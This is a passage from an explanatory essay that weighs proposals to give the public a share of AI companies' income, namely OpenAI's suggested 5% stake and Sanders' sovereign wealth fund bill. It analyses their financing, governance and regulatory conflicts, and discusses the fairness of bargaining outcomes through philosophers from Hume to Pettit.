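| 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | $201 billion | $590 | $30 |
| 50% of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | $2 trillion | $5,900 | $295 |
| The fund Sanders expects | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,029 |

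OpenAI would have to be worth $136 trillion, more than 100 times its November valuation, for a 5% stake to pay everyone $1,000 a year. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls the company's offer a bad bargain, because 5% wouldn't come close to covering the damage if AI were as disruptive as its makers expect.

The $7 trillion figure comes from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A half stake in the AI businesses is worth $7 trillion only if the businesses are worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX account for about $4 trillion, and some of that is SpaceX's rocket business, which the fund would not own. The other $10 trillion would have to come from companies such as chipmakers and data center owners, which is possible because chipmakers are among the world's most valuable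 companies.

Finding the cash for the yearly payments would be harder. Sanders told reporters that it would come from the companies' dividends, but acknowledged that many AI firms don't make a profit yet. Companies pay dividends to all their shareholders, so they would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the public to receive $350 billion from its half.

### Would the shares pay if a company resisted?

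Sanders's bill would make it hard for a company to withhold the shares. The company would have to issue them even if its own rules didn't allow it, and if it handed over too few, it would owe 60% instead of 50%. It would not escape the requirement by moving its headquarters abroad if its managers stayed in the United States along with at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income.

A company couldn't shrink the public's half by selling new shares either, because it would have to give the fund an equal number. A 5% stake in OpenAI would need similar protection. If OpenAI issued enough new shares to make up a quarter of the company, the public's 5% would fall to 3.75%. The stake would keep its value if the buyers paid a fair price, but it would lose value if insiders got the shares cheaply.

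However, the rule that protects the public's half would also discourage investment. Suppose an AI company is worth 100, with 50 belonging to the fund and 50 to private owners, and a new investor offers 10. After the investment, the fund still owns half of the company, and the new investor's shares must be worth 10. The original private owners get the rest, which is worth 50 only if the company is now worth 120. They would therefore reject an investment of 10 that added 19 to the company's value. The company could avoid this problem by borrowing instead, since the rule applies only to shares.

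Critics quoted by The Center Square warned that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them offshore. The rules on moving abroad partly address this objection, but they don't stop investors from backing foreign companies instead.

A company that handed over the shares could still refuse to pay dividends. With half the votes, Sanders's fund could elect directors who would pay dividends, but an owner of 5% could not.

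Even when the fund receives dividends, Congress might not pay them out to people. The text of Sanders's bill only authorizes Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, so lawmakers could spend less or choose public services over payments, although his office promised that the bill would "guarantee" that AI's benefits improve everyone's lives. No American could sue for the $1,000. Alaska's legislature has used the same freedom to pay residents much less than the state's dividend formula requires.

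### Who would control the shares?

Under Sanders's bill, a seven-person commission would vote the fund's shares. With half the votes, it could block any decision but couldn't pass one if all the other shareholders voted against it. Because many small shareholders don't vote, the commission would probably win most of the time.

The commission would also choose as many directors as its shares allowed. Under the bill, those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and solvency, even when this conflicts with the company's financial interests. They might therefore keep workers whom AI could replace, which would protect wages but reduce the dividends that fund the yearly payments.

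The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by the leaders of the House and Senate, and the Senate would confirm them. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. No more than four of the seven could belong to one party. But a party that held the presidency and both houses could eventually fill the other three seats with sympathetic independents.

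Nobody has announced who would vote the shares OpenAI might give. Axios reported that they could go into Trump accounts, investment accounts for children, or into another vehicle. Shares in personal accounts would be safer from a later government than shares in a federal fund, but accounts for children would leave out most adults, including those who lose their jobs to AI.

Sanders's fund might also sell its shares. The bill bars any yearly payout that would require the fund to sell shares, but it doesn't forbid the commission from selling them for other reasons, although Roll Call reported that it would. A later Congress could also change the law, sell everything and spend the proceeds. The fund would lack the constitutional protection against this that Alaska's fund has.

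### What about people outside the United States?

All of these proposals would pay only Americans. Yet Sanders's bill justifies public ownership on the grounds that AI's value comes from "humanity's collective intelligence," and Americans are about 4% of humanity. If the fund shared its $350 billion a year with all eight billion people, each would get about $44 a year.

Other governments could buy shares in AI companies. Singapore and Abu Dhabi already have large state investors, and Singapore's government can spend up to half of the expected long-run returns on its reserves. But the countries whose people would most need the income have the least money to invest.

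### How much of AI's income would the public need?

A payment of $1,000 a year wouldn't replace a wage. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) models what it would take to pay every American adult $12,000 a year, which would cost about 11% of national output. The model assumes that 42% of tasks can be automated and that costs such as computing and safety consume 60% of AI's income. The government then captures part of the rest through taxes or ownership.

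Nayebi calculates that if the government captured 14.5%, roughly the effective federal corporate tax rate, AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive as today's automation at those tasks. At 33%, AI would need to be only 3.2 times as productive. Raising the public share further would help less, so Nayebi concludes that governments don't need to nationalize AI companies.

The figure of 5.6 can't be right. Even if AI earned the whole national income, 60% would go on costs, and the government would get 14.5% of the remaining 40%. However productive AI becomes, the government would therefore get at most 5.8% of output, about half of what the payment costs.

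The model's production formula also gets the effect of better AI backwards, because it treats an improvement as if owners had to spread the same machines over more tasks. With Nayebi's central values and three units of capital per unit of labor, doubling AI's productivity cuts output by more than half. The multiples of 5.6 and 3.2 are therefore a poor guide to how good AI has to be.

The model's accounting is still useful for comparing the proposals. The next table keeps the 60% cost and the 14.5% tax. It assumes that the public also owns shares in every AI business and that companies pay out all their remaining profits.

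| How the public gets its share | Public share of AI income after costs | Most it could raise, as a share of output | AI income needed for the $12,000, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax alone | 14.5% | 5.8% | Impossible |
| Tax and 5% of the shares | 18.8% | 7.5% | Impossible |
| Nayebi's one-third benchmark | 33% | 13.2% | 83% |
| Tax and 50% of the shares | 57.3% | 22.9% | 48% |

To fund the payment, the public needs at least 27.5% of what remains after these costs. Half of the shares would be enough once AI earned about half of national income, but a 5% stake would never be enough, even if it covered every AI company.

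Cheaper AI would change this conclusion. If costs took 30% of AI's income instead of 60%, the minimum public share would fall to about 16%. The tax and a 5% stake could then fund the payment, but only if AI earned 84% of national income.

### Would a government regulate companies it owned?

A government that owns part of an AI company may be less willing to restrict it. Suppose releasing a model would raise OpenAI's value by $100 billion but do $4 billion of harm to the public. A government that weighed the harm only against its own financial gain would block the release if it owned no shares. With 5% of the shares, it would gain $5 billion and allow the release. With 50%, it would accept up to $50 billion of harm.

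The government already has an interest in AI companies' profits, because the federal corporate tax takes 21% of them. A 5% stake would add to this existing conflict of interest. Favoritism is a newer danger. If OpenAI gave the government shares and Anthropic didn't, the government would own part of one company while deciding whether both could release their models. This problem would be smaller if every leading developer contributed, as Altman wants, or if the government took half of each company, as Sanders proposes.

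News of OpenAI's offer came days after Washington delayed the company's model GPT-5.6. Altman had already been promoting the idea for months, so it can't have come from the delay. Still, a company has a reason to offer the government something when the government can hold back its products. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, one speaker mentioned theories that Altman wanted to befriend Trump or win government contracts.

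Sanders wants the public to have votes as well as money, so that it has "the ability to stand up and say no." Those votes would give the commission leverage over the companies, but they would also concentrate power. Today, a president who wanted AI companies to help watch political opponents would have to persuade or compel each company separately. With a loyal commission, the president could work through directors at all of them. Dividends from AI would also make the government less dependent on taxpayers, as oil revenue does in some countries.

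### What if the shares lose value?

Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the government would not. The government would not lose money it had invested, because it would get the shares free, but a 60% fall in share prices would cut the yearly payment from $1,029 to $412. Americans would feel a crash sooner than they would under Alaska's formula, because the bill bases payments on the fund's average value over one year, while Alaska's formula averages income over five.

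Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, reported that OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. How much a fall in AI companies' share prices would hurt the public depends on why they fell. If investors lost interest because AI couldn't replace many workers, most people would still have their wages and would have less need for payments from the public stakes.

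The public would do worse if AI replaced workers but competition kept AI companies' profits low. People would then lose their wages and own shares that paid little. Nayebi makes the related point that competition leaves less profit for governments to capture. Some of the gains from AI would reach people as lower prices, which are little help without an income. The rest would go to businesses that use AI, and neither OpenAI's offer nor Sanders's bill would give the public shares in most of those.

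### Could ordinary taxes do the same?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. For a company that pays out all its profits, a 5% public stake would raise about as much as increasing its federal tax rate from 21% to 25%. If the company earns 100 and pays 21 in tax, 79 is left for shareholders, and the public would receive 3.95 of that. A 50% stake would be equivalent to a tax rate of 60.5%.

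A tax has some advantages over public stakes. It can reach every profitable company, including the businesses that use AI, and it brings in money even when a company reinvests its profits instead of paying dividends. Lawmakers could also raise it gradually as AI replaced workers, without having to decide in advance which companies would earn the most.

Shares are harder for companies to escape than taxes. A company can reduce its American tax bill by reporting its profits in a country with lower taxes, but those profits still belong to its shareholders. Shares would also stay in public hands until someone sold them or gave them away. If AI companies grow as much as their investors hope, shares given now would rise in value without another vote in Congress to claim the increase.

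## Is a share set by threats a fair share?

Bargaining theory predicts that people who add nothing and can do no harm will get only what they can make alone. That result could be unjust even if the prediction is correct.

In *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined an extreme case in which rational creatures lived among us but were too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us regret mistreating them. He thought we would owe them "gentle usage" out of humanity, but not justice. They could own nothing against our will: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

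Hume thought of justice as a set of rules, such as respecting property and keeping promises, that people ought to follow because society benefits. The strong gain nothing by following these rules with creatures who can't resist them. By this reasoning, people who lived on an AI owner's gifts would have a claim to kindness but no right to the money.

Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage controversial. Hume's own examples give reason to doubt that kindness would be enough. He thought humans stand in this position toward animals, and he wrote that Europeans had been tempted to imagine they stood in it toward American Indians, and had then thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity."

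Elsewhere in the essay, though, Hume admitted that unequal property takes more satisfaction from the poor than it gives to the rich. He rejected equal shares mainly because he thought people would stop working hard and everyone would end up poor. That objection would be weaker if AI did the work, though someone would still need a reason to build the AI. But Hume judged property rules by the good of society, and he didn't count the weak creatures he imagined as part of it.

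### Morality as a bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from the terms that self-interested people would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes his rule for dividing the joint gain. Each party's concession is measured as a fraction of the most it could have gained, and the best deal makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible. With two parties, this gives the same split as Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, which is 55 and 45 in the first example. Gauthier revised his theory in 2013, but the new rule gives the same split in that example.

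Gauthier (1986) disagreed with Nash about where bargaining should start. In *Morals by agreement*, he rejected the threat point as the start and ruled out any advantage that people gain by making others worse off. The threats to block the roads and fence off the gardens moved the split from 55 and 45 to 53 and 47. Gauthier would ignore those threats and return to 55 and 45.

This rule also protects people who have very little. An owner who could make 990 alone might cut the yield of the people's gardens from 10 to 4 so that they would work for 7. Gauthier would start the bargaining from their original 10.

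But they would get nothing more than that. Lehning (1990) explains in *Right Constraints?* that Gauthier distinguished between worsening people's situation and failing to improve it by comparing their situation with what they could expect if the other party were absent. Workers who lose a wage of 45 to AI would never have had that wage without the owner, so on this test the owner has only stopped improving their situation.

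Gauthier's rule does not reliably protect even the 10, because it is for people who hope to cooperate. An owner who ruins the gardens gains 3 if the people then agree to work. If they refuse to work for someone who has robbed them, the owner still has 990 and is no worse off than before. A purely selfish owner therefore has no reason to obey the rule. Gauthier could insist that ruining the gardens is wrong anyway, but he would then be assuming part of the morality he set out to derive from self-interest.

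### The trumpeter and the pianist

The Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had already used bargaining theory to decide what is fair. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, a lecture published in 1955, he described two neighbors with a thin wall between them, Luke, who plays the piano, and Matthew, who plays the trumpet. They can practice only at the same hour, and each would most like to play alone. Failing that, Matthew would rather they both play than neither, while Luke would rather neither play. Braithwaite concluded that Matthew should get 26 evenings for every 17 that Luke gets.

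Nash's formula gives a similar result with simple numbers. Suppose an evening when only one of them plays is worth 10 to the player and nothing to the other. If both play, the evening is worth 2 to Matthew and −2 to Luke. Each threatens to play every evening until they agree. Matthew then gets 7, which is half of the 10 plus half of the difference of 4 between their payoffs if they disagree. He therefore plays alone on seven evenings out of ten.

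John Rawls objected to this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). If Matthew played the drums and didn't care whether Luke was playing too, Braithwaite's method would let him play every evening. A louder instrument gives Matthew more power over Luke, but it's hard to see why it should entitle him to more evenings. Rawls denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" was a principle of justice. He asked instead what rules people would choose if they didn't know their position in society. People who might turn out to be either the AI's owner or someone it had replaced would be unlikely to accept a 990 to 10 split.

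Brian Barry developed the objection in *Theories of Justice* (1989), which contrasts justice as mutual advantage, Gauthier's kind, with justice as impartiality. If people follow rules only because they benefit, the rules have to reflect their bargaining power, and when the balance of power changes, the stronger side has a reason to demand new ones. People could reasonably accept impartial rules whatever their position. Such rules can survive a shift in power, but only if the powerful want to act justly even when they lose by it. The dictator games suggest that many people have a motive of this kind and that it weakens easily.

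### People who cannot contribute

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argued that theories that treat justice as a bargain for mutual advantage fail people with severe disabilities. She says these theories confuse the people who make the rules with the people the rules are for. Someone with a severe mental disability may be unable to negotiate or to produce anything that others want, but still has a claim to health care, education and respect, which Nussbaum bases on human dignity. If AI made everyone's labor unnecessary, most people would also be unable to produce anything that others want, and a theory that bases their claims on usefulness would fail them too.

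Defenders of mutual advantage have three main replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and all of them could apply to people whom AI replaces:

- **Insurance.** Lawrence Becker argued that people would agree to insure each other against disability. If AI will replace ten workers out of 100 and nobody knows which ten, each could pay 4 into a fund that gives those ten people 40 each. But someone who already owns the AI runs no risk and has no selfish reason to pay.
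- **Trust.** Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argued that people who depend on others contribute by trusting them, since cooperation costs less where people trust each other. An owner whose machines do everything has little use for that trust.
- **Friends who can still bargain.** Andrew Cohen argued that if Bob will deal with Jane only if she agrees to respect his dog, Jane then has a duty to the dog as well. An engineer whom an AI company still needed could demand an income for her unemployed brother in the same way. His income would then depend on how much she cared about him.

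### Do AI companies deserve their income?

The philosopher Thomas Mulligan bases the case for sharing on what AI companies deserve. In *AI distribution and Shapley value*, a summary of his paper *What Do AI Companies Deserve?*, Mulligan (2026) argues that these companies don't deserve all their income, because other people supplied important parts of their models, including some of the algorithms and the public training data. He uses the Shapley value to separate the contributions and concludes that the income the companies deserve is plausibly small.

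The formula no longer measures bargaining power when it is used this way. Writers whose work has already trained a model are null players, so giving them credit means calculating shares as if they could still refuse.

The result also depends on who counts as a contributor. In the table, a model earns 100, and nobody can earn anything without the developer.

| Who counts as a contributor | Developer's Shapley value |
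|---|---|
| The developer and the public, counted as one party | 50 |
| The developer, all writers as one party, and all researchers as another | 33.3 |
| The same three and a chipmaker, all essential | 25 |
| The developer and 99 writers, all essential | 1 |
| The developer and 99 writers, any one of whom would be enough | 99 |

The last two rows describe very different kinds of data. Real training data is probably somewhere in between, since a model needs a great deal of text but could do without almost any single author. If each of the 99 writers adds the same amount, the developer gets 50.

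Researchers who use the Shapley value differ on whom to include. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) calculates shares for copyright owners, so the inventor of an unpatented algorithm gets no credit for it. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) points out that to divide credit among raw data, processed data and data services, one must first specify exactly what is being valued. Mulligan says his general point is robust, and most rows of the table support it, but the developer's share could be almost any size.

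Measuring contributions could also cost more than the data is worth. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* attributes this objection to AI companies and disputes it. Vincent (2026) would avoid much of the problem by presuming that part of AI's value comes from shared data and taxing that part, with 50% as a placeholder. A company could escape the tax by showing which data its model's abilities came from.

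### Weren't those inputs free to everyone?

An AI company can reply that anyone could have used the same research and public text. Hume noted that nobody claims air or water as property where there is plenty for all, and that using them freely wrongs no one. Published research is similar, because a company that uses a theorem doesn't stop anyone else from using it. An engineer who uses calculus owes nothing to Newton's heirs. The reply is weaker for copyrighted text, whose owners often deny that it was free to use.

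This is a good answer to the charge that the company owes a debt, but Mulligan claims only that the company doesn't deserve the income. If the inputs were free to everyone, a rival could have used them too. Suppose the company's model earns 100, and without the company a rival would have built one earning 90. By that comparison, the company added only 10.

Few people would want to apply that test generally, because it implies that a nurse whom another nurse could replace deserves almost nothing. LPE Project's *You Didn't Earn That* accepts that well-functioning labor markets tend to pay people what their labor is in one sense worth, but denies that this justifies enormous salaries. Any measure of what people deserve also has to allow for risk. If nine out of ten AI companies fail, investors who put $1 into each need to get $10 back from the survivor to break even.

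Mulligan would tax AI systems according to their ability. A talented person can avoid income tax by working less, because the tax office can observe earnings but not talent. Officials could observe an AI system's ability and charge a fixed tax based on it, so a company couldn't lower its tax by using the system less. In his model, the tax leaves the most profitable systems with the same profit as the others. That could discourage companies from building better systems, unless the tax allowed for their cost.

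It's also unclear who deserves the money that the companies don't deserve. *Sharing the Algorithm* (Bearer-Friend and Polcz, 2025) considers giving the public part ownership of generative AI because the public's creations made the technology possible. But some people wrote far more than others, and young children wrote nothing. If shares depended on contributions, people who had contributed nothing would get nothing, as they do under Gauthier's theory. Including them requires a reason that doesn't depend on contribution, such as Nussbaum's.

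### An income that nobody can insist on

Suppose an owner who makes 990 alone gives the people 300 every year. They live well, and nobody could have made the owner pay. Under Gauthier's theory, neither giving the 300 nor stopping would be wrong. Hume might say that stopping would be inhumane, but not unjust.

There is a serious case that only the outcome matters. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is whether everyone has enough, and by that standard these people may have nothing to complain about. A legal right to the 300 would then be useful only if it made the payments more reliable, which it might not. If a generous owner has a 1% chance of stopping each year, the people have an 82% chance of being paid for 20 years in a row. If they instead have a legal right that lawmakers have a 3% chance of abolishing each year, the chance falls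 to 54%, so anyone who cares only about the money should prefer the gift.

Hume also thought that justice would be pointless if everyone had more than they could want. But in the world he imagined, people could take what they needed without asking an owner.

For Philip Pettit, that difference determines whether people are free. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argued that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped, but is still a slave. People who need an owner's 300 have reason to keep the owner happy, so they may hesitate to criticize the owner in public or vote for a tax on AI.

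Someone who cares only about outcomes can agree that this fear is a harm, and count it against the gift. They would disagree with Pettit about people who aren't afraid, perhaps because they don't know the payments could stop. Pettit would say these people are still under the owner's power, while on the outcome view they have lost nothing.

Thomas Simpson objected to Pettit's view in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). He argued that enough people acting together could always dominate any individual, so nobody could be free in Pettit's sense. Pettit responds to worries about state power by arguing that a government doesn't dominate its citizens if they share control of it equally. On this view, an income that voters can defend would be better than the same income from an owner, even if it were no more reliable. People with severe disabilities will still depend on carers, but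 the law can require that care and let others enforce it for them.

Some writers want the public to control AI as well as share in its profits. Jacobin's *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* (2026) argues that people deserve this control because companies built AI from humanity's creative work. Pettit's argument for control is stronger in one respect, because it would also cover people who had created nothing. But it doesn't determine how large anyone's income should be. People could also escape dependence by threatening revolt, but by Rawls's standard, basing their share on the size of the threat would be no fairer than basing it on the loudness of Matthew's trumpet.

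The two sides disagree less about what a well-meaning owner should do. An owner who intends to keep paying could put shares yielding 300 a year into a trust the people control. The owner would give up little except the power to stop paying.
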